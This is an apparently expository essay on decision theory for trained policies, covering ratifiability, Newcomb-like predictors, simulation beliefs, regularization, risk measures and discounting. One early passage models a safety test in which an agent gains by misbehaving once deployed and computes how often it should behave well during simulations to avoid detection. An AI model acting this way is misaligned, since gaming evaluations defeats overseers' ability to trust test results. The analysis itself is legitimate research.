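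Gurobi established the best score in the smaller problems that the paper highlights, and the gradient and regret-matching methods reached it too. These methods did less well on some random problems. In one with about 24,000 nodes, they converged to typical scores of 0.66 to 0.68, while Gurobi found a policy worth 0.72 before running out of time. The lower-scoring policies are ratifiable to within a small error, so they have action-level descriptions even though Gurobi found a better policy.

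### Ratifiable policies that score badly

With different payoffs, the driver can have a ratifiable policy that scores only half as much as the best one. If the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and the end of the road 2, then J(p) = 1 − p + 2p², and the best policy is to keep driving, which scores 2. Always exiting scores 1, but it is ratifiable. A driver with that policy knows he is at the first intersection. He exits because if he continued just this once, he would exit at the second intersection and get 0.

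Continuing with probability 1/4 is also ratifiable. The beliefs are then 4/5 and 1/5, and both actions are worth 0.8. This policy scores 0.875, the lowest of any policy. It passes the single-action test because the slope of J is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, and the test can't distinguish them. Gradient training would rarely stop at this policy, since any small change in p leads away from it, but training could well end at "always exit" if it started with p below 1/4.

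The same thing can happen in a safety test. One of the simulation problems in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* has an agent that earns 10 for misbehaving once deployed and 1 for behaving well. The tester can run up to two simulations first, going ahead with each with probability 4/5, and the agent gets nothing if it misbehaves in one. If g is the probability of behaving well, then

J(g) = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g)

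The first factor is the probability of being deployed. The best policy for the agent behaves well about 55% of the time and scores 2.43. Always misbehaving scores 2, and both policies are ratifiable. An agent that always misbehaves values behaving well once at 1.8 and misbehaving at 2, because it expects to fail the next simulation if there is one. Training gets stuck at always misbehaving if the initial probability of behaving well is below about 2%, and from any higher starting point it moves towards 55%.

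An evidential agent with double halving avoids these traps when there is only one observation, because it compares whole values of p or g. With several observations it can still get stuck, because it revises its response to only one observation at a time. Tewolde and colleagues give a game in which such an agent stays at a score of 1 when the best policy scores 1.25, because reaching the better score requires changing two responses together.

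### How much the description predicts

In the umbrella problem, one could work out the beliefs first and then derive the best action. But the driver's beliefs depend on his policy, because how often he reaches the second intersection depends on how often he continues at the first. To calculate his beliefs, one has to start with a known policy, or guess one and check it.

Even so, the description rules out some policies, unlike the utility function that rewards an agent for doing whatever it does. The payoffs and the model of the road are fixed in advance, and a formula gives the beliefs. With the original payoffs, every value of p except 2/3 fails the test, because continuing is better below 2/3 and exiting is better above it.

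At 2/3, though, the driver is indifferent. Exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, as is any mixture of them, so a driver who maximizes expected utility could just as well always exit. The description allows him to continue two times out of three but gives him no reason to. One could recover 2/3 from his beliefs, since a probability of 3/5 of being at the first intersection fits only p = 2/3, but only because those beliefs came from the policy. The evidential driver with double halving does have a reason to choose 2/3, because he uses J to compare probabilities of continuing, which in this problem is the same as choosing the whole policy.

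Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics describes a case where the causal driver is no longer content with his policy. Suppose that at an intersection he can replace his policy for the rest of the trip with "continue with probability p*", and he believes that he would have declined the same offer earlier. If he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection and 2/5 to being at the second, switching to p* = 1/3 has an expected score of 1.8, against 1.6 for keeping his current policy. But a driver who accepts will always do so at the first intersection, which lowers his average score from 4/3 to 1. So a policy can pass the test for every action available in training and still be described as an agent that would make a harmful choice once it can change several actions at once.

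Aumann, Hart and Perry argued that the single-action view is the only correct one, because a driver at one intersection can't determine what he does at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that it is just as mysterious for him to assume that changing his action now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. Although the slope calculation doesn't settle which way a person ought to reason, it favours the causal view with thirding beliefs as a description of the policies gradient training produces, because that view fits every policy to which training can converge.

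## When the world responds to the policy itself

The absent-minded driver's road stays the same whatever his policy is, but other agents face a world that responds directly to their policy, for example because someone predicts what they will do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

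An agent whose policy is to take one box gets $1,000,000, and an agent whose policy is to take both gets $1,000, so the best policy takes one box. But the contents of the boxes are settled by the time the agent chooses, and taking both gets $1,000 more whatever they are. A causal decision theorist with ordinary beliefs therefore takes both. The optimal policy isn't ratifiable, even though the agent has forgotten nothing. The proof that optimal policies are ratifiable fails here because it depends on the assumption that a change of policy affects the world only through the agent's actions.

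Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, describe a milder case with self-driving cars. Suppose a car picks careful or aggressive driving at random each morning. Other drivers can't tell which it picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving gets better results. If the manufacturer then makes every car careful and people find out, some will cut in front of the cars, and journeys will take longer. Bell and colleagues cite reports that people already bully cautious self-driving cars.

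The "best" policy here is the one that scores highest in a world that has already responded to it. Cooper and colleagues point out that a causal decision theorist might reject this standard even when committing in advance. If the predictor made its prediction at the agent's birth, based on the agent's DNA, a commitment made in adulthood couldn't cause the million to be there.

### Believing that one may be the prediction

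One way to predict an agent is to run a copy of it. An agent looking at the boxes might therefore be the copy, in which case its choice determines whether the predictor puts in the million. If the agent assigns probability 1/2 to being the copy, taking one box gains 1/2 × $1,000,000 and loses 1/2 × $1,000, an expected net gain of $499,500. The causal agent then takes one box, provided that it cares about the real agent's money even if it is the copy. Cooper and colleagues ask how widely this fix applies and which self-locating beliefs it requires.

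The right probability is less obvious if the predictor is correct only 75% of the time. Judged in advance, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000, a difference of $499,000. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor with a coin toss. On heads, it ignores the agent and fills the opaque box half the time. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. As in the Sleeping Beauty problem, there is one decision after heads and there are two after tails. Generalized thirding gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the three possible positions: real after heads, real after tails, and simulated. Taking one box therefore gains

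1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 ≈ 332,667

This is 499,000 divided by 1.5, the expected number of decisions. The driver's expected utilities were related to the slope of J in the same way.

A causal halver gives the simulation a probability of 1/4 and also takes one box, but only because the prize is so large. If the opaque box could hold only $2,500, the halver would take both, even though the policy of taking one would still be better by $250.

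### Dependence functions

Cooper and colleagues use "dependant" for anything in the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. A dependence function F takes the policy and returns the probability of each of the dependant's actions. If p is the probability of taking one box, the 75% predictor fills the opaque box with probability F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. For an exact copy of the agent, F(p) = p.

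Some dependence functions could come from simulations. The dependant would run the agent N times, look at the N actions, and respond with probabilities that depend only on those actions. If the agent has two actions and takes the first with probability p, the probability of each sequence of N actions is a product of N factors, each equal to p or 1 − p. The probability of a response is the sum of these products, each multiplied by the probability of that response given the sequence, which can't be negative. So every response probability is a polynomial in p and 1 − p with non-negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues also prove the converse, that if every response probability has this form, some scheme of simulations produces the dependence function.

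A predictor that simulates N copies of the agent can't produce every polynomial in p. Suppose it has to fill the opaque box with probability 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an agent that tosses a fair coin and 0 for an agent that always does the same thing. If all N copies take both boxes, the predictor has to leave the opaque box empty, because an agent with p = 0 always produces that result and its box must never be filled. But an agent with p = 1/2 produces the same result with probability 1/2^N, and its box must always be filled, so no number of simulations is enough.

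If F is merely continuous, the dependant can approximate it by sampling the agent many times and applying F to the observed frequencies. The best policies in these approximate problems approach the best policies in the original one. But a limit of ratifiable policies need not be ratifiable in the original problem. Cooper and colleagues describe a problem in which approximations to F can have ever smaller wiggles, each creating a flat spot in J. Suitably placed wiggles can make any policy the limit of ratifiable ones.

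### The twins

In Cooper and colleagues' main example, the world's dependence on the policy is nonlinear. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate by keeping quiet or defect by testifying. Theodora decides on two separate awakenings, with a drug making her forget the first, and counts as cooperating only if she keeps quiet both times. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only she cooperates. Cooperating therefore always lowers her payoff by 2, and Theodora's cooperation always raises it by 3.

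The twins reason alike. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each awakening with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Her score is

J(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

This F is what would result if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Two awakenings with three simulations each, plus the real Dorothea, make seven decision points, so thirding gives Dorothea a probability of 1/7 of being herself. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then changes the chance that Theodora cooperates on that awakening by 2/3, and this helps only if Theodora cooperates on the other awakening as well. The expected gain from cooperating is

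6/7 × 3 × F(p) × (4/3)p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2

Multiplying this by 7 gives 24F(p)p(1 − p) − 2, which is the slope of J. Three policies are ratifiable:

| Probability of cooperating | Score | Position on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | local maximum |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | global minimum |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | global maximum |

Dorothea's belief that she may be a simulation makes both her best policy and her worst policy ratifiable. Always cooperating also scores 2.08 but isn't ratifiable. If every simulation cooperates, no single one can change the majority, so the only effect cooperating can have is to lose her 2 if she is real.

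### Beliefs without simulations

In a second version, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, so if she intends to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks Theodora will cooperate on both awakenings with that same probability, and therefore on each with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). Dorothea's score is 2.1 + 0.8p, so she does best by always intending to cooperate. But the square root isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations reproduces it.

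Ratifiability depends only on the slope of J at the current policy, so the agent's beliefs need to capture only how F responds to small changes. Cooper and colleagues' rule for this is generalized generalized thirding. For each dependant j, it uses a weight ρ_j and a response τ_j(a) to each action a, chosen so that

F_j(π + ε(a − π)) ≈ F_j(π) + ε ρ_j [τ_j(a) − F_j(π)]

with an error that shrinks faster than ε. The left-hand side is the dependant's behaviour after the agent shifts a little probability towards action a. The right-hand side says that the dependant moves towards τ_j(a) at ρ_j times the rate. The agent's probability for being at a decision point of dependant j is proportional to ρ_j times the expected number of times that point occurs. If the agent takes action a there, it expects the dependant to act according to τ_j(a). For an exact copy, ρ_j = 1 and τ_j(a) = a fit the formula.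 If every dependant is an exact copy and has these values, the rule is ordinary generalized thirding.

Suitable weights exist whenever F is differentiable. Cooper and colleagues prove that a policy is then ratifiable exactly when no small change improves it to first order. Every optimal policy meets this condition. If F also has a simulation model, both methods give the same policies. An agent with several observations applies the rule to each one separately, keeping its responses to the others fixed.

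For the medicated Dorothea, weights of 0.8 for her own decision and 2 for each of Theodora's work. The probability that she is Dorothea is then 0.8/4.8, or 1/6, and in that case cooperating lowers the payoff by 2. If she is at one of Theodora's awakenings, cooperating raises by 0.2 the chance that Theodora cooperates both times, which is worth 0.6. The expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6. Multiplying by the total weight, 4.8, gives 0.8, the slope of J.

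### Where no reasonable belief works

The repair sometimes fails when F is discontinuous. Suppose a predictor leaves an agent a bottle of wine, which it has poisoned if there was any chance that the agent would drink. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent who expects never to drink can infer that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, drinking would gain 1. If it is a simulation, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink anyway. Drinking therefore has the higher expected utility if there is any positive probability that it is the real agent.

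Cooper and colleagues turn this into an impossibility theorem by requiring a theory of self-locating beliefs to be faithful and not fanciful. A theory is faithful if, whenever a problem contains an exact copy of the agent that exists with positive probability, the agent assigns positive probability to being that copy and believes that choosing an action makes the copy more likely to take that action than choosing any other would. A theory is fanciful if it ever assigns positive probability to a situation that can't occur under the agent's policy. Generalized generalized thirding meets both requirements. They prove that if dependence functions may be discontinuous, no theory that meets both makes the best policy ratifiable in every problem, and the wine problem is the counterexample.

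A distorted belief does fit the policy. An agent that is sure it is real but wrongly thinks the chance of poison is above 1/101 won't drink. That belief is unrealistic, since an agent that never drinks never encounters poisoned wine.

The theorem may matter less for trained networks. Networks usually turn scores into action probabilities with the softmax formula, which never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. The predictor poisons the wine even if the probability of drinking is one in a billion, so an agent with true beliefs should refuse it. Bell and colleagues also expect many real environments to respond continuously. Someone with the agent's source code may be unable to extract its exact probabilities but can estimate them by sampling, and a response based on samples changes continuously with those probabilities.

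Shared randomness is another obstacle. Suppose the agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and a predictor has put $3 in whichever box a simulated copy did not take, or in a random box if the copy took neither. If the agent and the copy randomize independently, choosing a box at random earns $0.50 on average. But if they use the same random numbers, as two runs of a program with the same seed would, any box the agent takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. That policy isn't ratifiable either. An agent that expects to follow it thinks each box has a 50% chance of holding $3, so it would rather pay $1 to take one.

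### Counterfactual mugging

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a trustworthy predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying looks like a pure loss. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay, while an agent that follows updateless decision theory pays because its decision influences what happens on heads as well as tails.

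Some of Nesov's commenters reply that the agent might be Omega's simulation. If the coin landed heads and Omega is running a copy of the agent to see how it reacts to "tails", the copy hears the same request. A causal agent that assigns probability 1/2 to being that copy values paying at $4,950, so it pays. But this agent has to doubt that the coin landed tails, which the problem stipulates. An agent in Newcomb's problem can suspect that it is simulated without doubting anything it has been told.

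### A credence or a piece of bookkeeping

It is reasonable to take the simulation belief literally when the predictor runs copies, because a copy has the same evidence as the original and neither can rule out being the copy. For predictors that don't run copies, Cooper and colleagues suggest that what an agent might be should perhaps depend only on how things behave or function. Anything certain to act exactly as the agent does would then count as a copy.

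That is harder to accept in the case of Theodora, who resembles Dorothea only roughly. Cooper and colleagues mention twins whose shoes are different colours. Dorothea can see her own shoes, but for causal reasoning to support the best policy, she may need to give positive probability to being the twin with the other pair.

The weights are also not unique. When the medicated Dorothea always intends to cooperate, giving each decision a weight of 1 works as well as the earlier weights. Her probability of being herself is then 1/3 instead of 1/6. The expected gain from cooperating is 4/15, and multiplying it by the new total weight of 3 gives the same slope, 0.8. Nothing about Dorothea's situation favours one of these probabilities over the other. In her case they seem to be just numbers that make an action-by-action calculation agree with J.

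The two readings can lead to different predictions. Suppose an agent facing the 75% predictor receives proof that it is not a simulation. If the agent really believed it might be one, it will now take both boxes. If the belief was only a way of redescribing its policy, we cannot use it to predict how the agent will respond to the proof.

### What reinforcement learning finds

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the Q-value of each action from experience and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner takes one box. Taking one box pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and taking both pays 5 more in either case. The policy's average payoff is 5 + 5p, so always taking one box is best. But whatever p is, the learner finds that taking both pays 5 more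 on average. If it converges while continuing to explore, it ends up always taking both boxes and gets 5 instead of 10.

More generally, Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the policy is ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. Ratifiability here assumes that the agent does not think it might be a simulation. A learner that stops exploring can also settle on taking one box, because it may never find out that taking both pays more.

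A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously, but the learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where he expects the agent to be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose between the two cities with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest can't do this, so its policy never settles. In a variant with uneven payoffs, learners that used the softmax formula usually converged if they reduced their randomness slowly. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem in which such learners almost surely never converge, so there is no final policy to describe.

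They leave policy-gradient methods for future work, but the calculation for their Newcomb's problem is short. If q₁ and q₂ are the average payoffs from taking one box and both boxes, the slope of J is

(q₁ − q₂) + p × dq₁/dp + (1 − p) × dq₂/dp = −5 + 10 = 5

The simplest policy-gradient method compares actions under the current policy, so its gradient estimate includes the −5 but omits the 10, which comes from the predictor's response to a change of policy. The method therefore moves towards taking both boxes even though J rises with p.

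Research on performative reinforcement learning deals with the same problem in systems such as recommenders, whose users adapt to the policy. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a stable policy, which is best in the environment it produces, from an optimal one, which scores highest once the environment has responded. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is stable and taking one is optimal. A common method repeatedly retrains the policy against the environment that the last version produced, which in Newcomb's problem leads to taking both boxes after one round.

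When the environment's response to a policy can jump, even stability is hard to reach. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, considers learners that draw a policy at random from a collection for each episode. These learners can always bring the gain from small policy changes close to zero, if the gain is measured with the environment's responses held fixed. But in one of Mandal's examples, every such collection leaves a substantial gain from some larger change.

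Chen and Huang aim for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm estimates the full slope of J by trying slightly different policies and comparing their scores after the environment has responded. They prove that it converges to the best policy if the environment responds smoothly and the score includes a large enough bonus for randomizing. Without such a bonus, a learner that follows the full slope in Newcomb's problem learns to take one box, and describing it as a causal agent requires simulation beliefs. Describing the value-based learner that takes both boxes as a causal agent requires only accurate beliefs about what the boxes contain.

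## Risk, penalties, discounting and limited networks

Bonuses for randomizing, like Chen and Huang's, are common in reinforcement learning, and a policy trained with one maximizes something other than average reward. Designers also change the score in other ways, such as counting only the worst outcomes or giving later rewards less weight. The proof that an optimal policy takes the best action at each observation requires that the score be linear in the probabilities of outcomes, that the utility stay the same from one decision to the next, and that the policy be free to set each response separately. When one of these conditions fails, the policy can often still be described action by action, but with altered utilities or distorted beliefs.

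### Paying the agent to randomize

The usual bonus is the policy's entropy, which is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. Suppose action A pays 1, action B pays 0, and the entropy has a weight of 1. The score is

J(π) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) − Σ_a π(a) log π(a)

where r(a) is the reward and the logarithm is natural. J is highest when each action's probability is proportional to e^r(a), so the best policy takes A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27. If we describe this policy as maximizing the original reward, it makes a mistake 27% of the time.

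The two sums are also the average of an altered reward, r(a) − log π(a). This is 1 + 0.31 for A and 0 + 1.31 for B, so both actions are worth 1.31. The policy therefore maximizes the altered reward, but with these values fixed, any other mixture would do just as well, as with the driver at 2/3. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) show in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that a similar equality holds at every step of longer tasks, with Q-values in place of r(a).

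The altered reward can be understood by imagining an opponent who changes the rewards after seeing the policy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that a policy's score with the entropy bonus equals its average reward in the worst case over a certain set of reward functions. They also trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle. The policy trained without the bonus always used one route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the policy trained with it used many routes and often got past. Their guarantee for changes to the environment itself, such as the obstacle, requires training on a more pessimistic reward than the one the designer cares about.

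With a plain entropy bonus, the opponent changes the rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B to 1.31 each. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the opponent only ever raises rewards under this bonus. They prefer to analyse the KL penalty, Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which measures how far the policy departs from a reference policy π₀. If the reference is a fair coin toss, using this penalty instead of the bonus lowers every policy's score by 0.69, so the best policy is unchanged. Both altered rewards are now 0.62, which means the opponent has lowered the reward for A by 0.38 and raised the reward for B by 0.62.

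This opponent can take an amount Δ(a) off the reward for each action a, but Σ_a π₀(a) e^Δ(a) can't exceed 1, so lowering one reward means raising another. Against the worst changes allowed, always taking A earns 0.31, tossing a coin earns 0.5, and taking A with probability 0.73 and the other action with probability 0.27 earns 0.62. An agent that believed it faced such an opponent would have a reason to randomize in exactly these proportions, but it would have no such reason if the altered rewards were held fixed.

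The original rewards can be recovered from the policy only if the penalty is known. Suppose the reference policy takes B 90% of the time. The best policy under the KL penalty then takes B 77% of the time, and someone who didn't know about the penalty would conclude that the system prefers B, even though A has the higher reward. Without limits on the reward, the description again fits any policy that gives every action some probability. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) sets the reward for each action to log π(a), which makes π the best policy under an entropy bonus.

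### Counting only the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst half. Banking regulations use it, and so do researchers who want a trained system to avoid disasters. If α is the fraction of outcomes that counts, then

CVaR_α = min_ξ Σ_x ξ(x) x, where ξ(x) ≤ P(x)/α

Here x is an outcome, P(x) is its true probability, and ξ is a set of pessimistic probabilities that add up to 1. If each true probability can be multiplied by at most 1/α, the average is lowest when the worst outcomes get as much weight as possible and the others get none. Scoring the worst outcomes is therefore the same as taking an expected value under distorted beliefs.

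*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows why this doesn't settle how to describe the policy. Half the time the agent receives 10. The other half it chooses between a safe action, which yields 0, and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. A policy's score is the average of the worst half of its outcomes. The table gives four sets of probabilities and the expected value of each policy under them. The first probability column is for the case where the agent has the choice and the gamble would lose, and the second is for the case where it has the choice and the gamble would win.

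| Source of the probabilities | Choice, gamble loses | Choice, gamble wins | No choice | Value of gambling | Value of playing safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 25 | 5 |
| Worst half if the agent gambles | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | −14 | 6 |
| Worst half if it plays safe | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Step-by-step calculation | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |

Gambling scores −14 and playing safe scores 0, so the best policy plays safe. This policy maximizes expected reward only if the agent believes that the gamble loses at least two-thirds of the time. The pessimistic probabilities that give gambling its score of −14 meet this condition, because under them the gamble always loses. But those that give playing safe its score of 0 leave the odds of the gamble unchanged, so an agent who believed them would value gambling at 40 and choose it. Each policy's score is therefore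 an expected value under some pessimistic belief, but the belief that gives the best policy its score may not justify following that policy.

A popular method for maximizing CVaR, proposed by Chow and colleagues in 2015, ran into this problem. It works backwards from the last step, as Bellman's equation does, and adds a current risk level to the state. Hau and colleagues show that it gives a best score of 4 in the example, though no policy scores more than 0. The error arises because the method has the agent choose its action after the pessimist has set the probabilities, when the pessimist should be responding to the agent's policy. Using finer risk levels doesn't fix the error, and several later algorithms inherited it.

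The method does give the right CVaR for a fixed policy that ignores the risk level. A similar method for entropic value at risk, which limits the pessimist by KL divergence, fails even for such a policy. A step-by-step method works for value at risk, which is a single quantile of the outcomes. Its formula takes a maximum over the weights, so it doesn't matter whether the agent's choice or the weights come first.

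Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to risk levels that can't be consistent. In a version of the problem with three actions, the method's policy takes one action when the current level is at most 0.5 and another when it is higher. The method assigns a level of 0.5, but the worst half of the outcomes corresponds to a level of 1, at which the policy would have acted differently. They also show that agents starting with levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 can all arrive in the same state with a current level of 0.5 and each need a different action, so the state and current risk level aren't enough to determine the best action.

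Keeping the true beliefs and changing the utility is easier. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Return Capping* that a policy maximizes CVaR if it maximizes the average of min(R, C), where R is the total reward and the cap C is the α-quantile of R under the best policy. In the example the cap is 0, so a win of 100 counts as 0. The gamble then has an expected utility of −20 at its true odds, so the agent plays safe.

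The cap applies to the total, so the value of a further win depends on what the agent has already earned. In one of Mead and colleagues' test problems, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each of which it wins with probability 0.8. Betting everything each time maximizes the average, at about 268 tokens, but leaves the agent with nothing 74% of the time. An agent with a capped utility has less reason to bet as its total approaches the cap, so the state in its action-level description must include that total. The cap comes from the best policy, so the description also requires knowing something about that policy in advance. Mead and colleagues' algorithm estimates the cap during training.

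### Local utility

The altered reward r(a) − log π(a) and the capped total are both what the economist Mark Machina called a local utility function. In 1982 he showed that someone whose preferences between gambles violate expected utility theory still behaves like an expected-utility maximizer when comparing gambles that differ only slightly, if those preferences are smooth.

The argument carries over to policies. Let d(x) be how often outcome x occurs, let J be a smooth function of these frequencies, and let d* be the frequencies under the best policy. The local utility of x is the slope of J in d(x), measured at d*:

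u(x) = ∂J/∂d(x)

Now let the agent follow some other policy, with frequencies d, in a small fraction ε of episodes. J changes by

ε Σ_x u(x) [d(x) − d*(x)]

plus terms in ε² and higher. This sum can't be positive, or the original policy wouldn't have been the best. So no policy has a higher expected u than the best policy does. If the other conditions hold, such as perfect recall, the policy then has an action-level description with true beliefs and utility u. For the entropy bonus, the slope is r(a) − log π(a) minus a constant. CVaR isn't smooth when there are only a few possible outcomes, but the capped total does the same job.

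*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea to train agents on scores that depend on how often they take each action in each state. One such score penalizes the squared difference between the agent's frequencies and those of an expert it should imitate. Suppose a cleaning robot imitates a caretaker who spends 70% of the time in the kitchen and 30% in the hall, but the robot has to charge in the hall and can spend at most 60% of its time in the kitchen. It scores best by spending 60% of its time in the kitchen and 40% in the hall. At that split, the local utility is 0.2 for the kitchen and −0.2 for the hall, so the robot behaves as if it prefers the kitchen.

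If the owner moves the charger so that the robot could spend 90% of its time in the kitchen, a robot maximizing that utility would spend the full 90% there. A robot trained on the original score in the new layout would stop at 70%. The local utility for this new policy is zero in both rooms, so every policy maximizes it. A local utility is specific to one policy in one environment, and using it to predict behaviour in a different environment can give badly wrong results.

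Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for some scores, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies as the score. For any ordinary reward, at least one best policy is deterministic, but a score that favors visiting states equally often may require randomizing. Their algorithm instead changes the reward each round. It sets the reward from the slope of the score at the average visit frequencies so far, then trains a policy on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The average converges to the best visit frequencies.

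### When the later chooser disagrees

With some ways of discounting, an agent will abandon its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t), a form of hyperbolic discounting, which many psychologists think fits human behaviour better than exponential discounting. At time 0, the agent compares a reward of 5 at time 2 with a reward of 8 at time 3. The 5 is worth 5/3, or 1.67, and the 8 is worth 8/4, or 2, so the agent plans to wait for the 8. At time 2, the 5 is available immediately and worth its full 5, while the 8 is one step away and worth 8/2, or 4, so the agent now prefers the 5.

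With exponential weights γ^t, the comparison is between 5 and 8γ at both times, so the choice stays the same. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites a proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

Training that scores whole episodes from time 0 favours waiting for the 8. The later chooser's utility must use the planner's weights to keep to that plan, 1/3 for a reward at time 2 and 1/4 for a reward at time 3. A one-step delay from time 2 then reduces a reward's value by a quarter instead of a half, so the 8 is as good as an immediate 6. But a one-step delay from time 0 must still reduce the value by half, so this utility depends on the time since the start of the episode. An agent without a clock can't always follow the best plan, because the best action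 in a state can depend on when the agent gets there.

We can also leave the rewards undiscounted and distort the agent's beliefs. Eysenbach and Levine note that exponential discounting is equivalent to a constant chance at each step that the episode ends. Similarly, we can treat 1/(1 + t) as the agent's probability that the episode lasts until time t. If the episode is still going at time 2, the chance that it lasts until time 3 is (1/4)/(1/3), or 75%. Waiting for the 8 then has an expected value of 6, so the agent waits. This belief is false if episodes in training never end early, but it reproduces the best policy.

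Skalse and Abate use a gym membership to distinguish three kinds of agent. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. A "resolute" agent joins and exercises anyway. A "naïve" agent joins and then goes home, which is worth −1. A "sophisticated" agent foresees that it would go home, so it never joins, which is worth 0.

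Only the resolute policy is optimal ex ante, that is, as judged from the start. Describing the naïve agent action by action requires attributing to it a false belief about its own later actions, since it joins only because it expects to exercise. The sophisticated agent has no false beliefs, but it restarts its discounting at every step and so does worse ex ante than the resolute agent.

Scores based on risk can cause similar reversals. Suppose the agent in Hau and colleagues' example loses 100 whenever it has no choice, and its score is the average of the worst 70% of outcomes. In advance, the worst 70% under gambling consists of those losses and every lost gamble, so gambling scores −86 and playing safe scores −71. If the choice comes up and the agent applies the same rule to what can still happen, the worst 70% includes some wins, so gambling scores 14 and playing safe scores 0. *Markov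 Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only risk measures without such reversals are those that apply a rule again at each step. Mead and colleagues warn that the step-by-step version of CVaR is hard to interpret and can make an agent too cautious or too optimistic.

### One action for two observations

Suppose a network is so small that it has to take the same action whether a lamp is red or green. The colours are equally likely. Going left earns a reward of 3 if the lamp is red, going right earns a reward of 2 if it is green, and the reward is otherwise 0. Going left earns 1.5 on average and going right earns 1, so the best policy for this network is to go left.

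When the lamp is green, though, going left earns nothing. If c is the agent's credence that the lamp is red, going left is worth 3c and going right is worth 2(1 − c). Going left makes sense only if c is at least 0.4, but the true probability of red when the lamp is green is 0. An agent would have such a credence if it thought its colour sensor was wrong at least 40% of the time, or if it couldn't see the lamp.

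These beliefs fit the policy, but they may not correspond to anything inside the network. The network might detect the colour accurately but be unable to act on it. Better evidence about the colour would then leave its behaviour unchanged, whereas the same evidence would make an agent that distrusted its sensor start going right under a green lamp.

Most networks are less restricted than this, but their responses still share parameters. For a shared parameter θ, the slope of J is

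dJ/dθ = Σ_o F(o) Σ_a [∂π(a | o)/∂θ] × (expected utility of a at o)

where F(o) is again the expected number of times observation o occurs. Training can stop when the total is zero, even if the terms for individual observations are large.

Suppose a slightly more flexible network goes left with probability p when the lamp is red and p² when it is green. Its score is

J(p) = 1.5p + 1 − p²

The slope is 1.5 − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.75. The network gets its best score there, 1.56, compared with 2.5 for an agent that responds to each colour separately. At this point the network goes left 75% of the time under a red lamp and 56% of the time under a green one. Raising p further would improve the response to red and worsen the response to green at the same rate, so training stops.

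Going left is better by 3 when the lamp is red and going right is better by 2 when it is green, so neither response is the best under true beliefs. An agent that maximizes expected reward would be willing to mix its actions only if its credence in red were exactly 0.4 under both colours. Gradient training has therefore stopped at a policy that isn't ratifiable.

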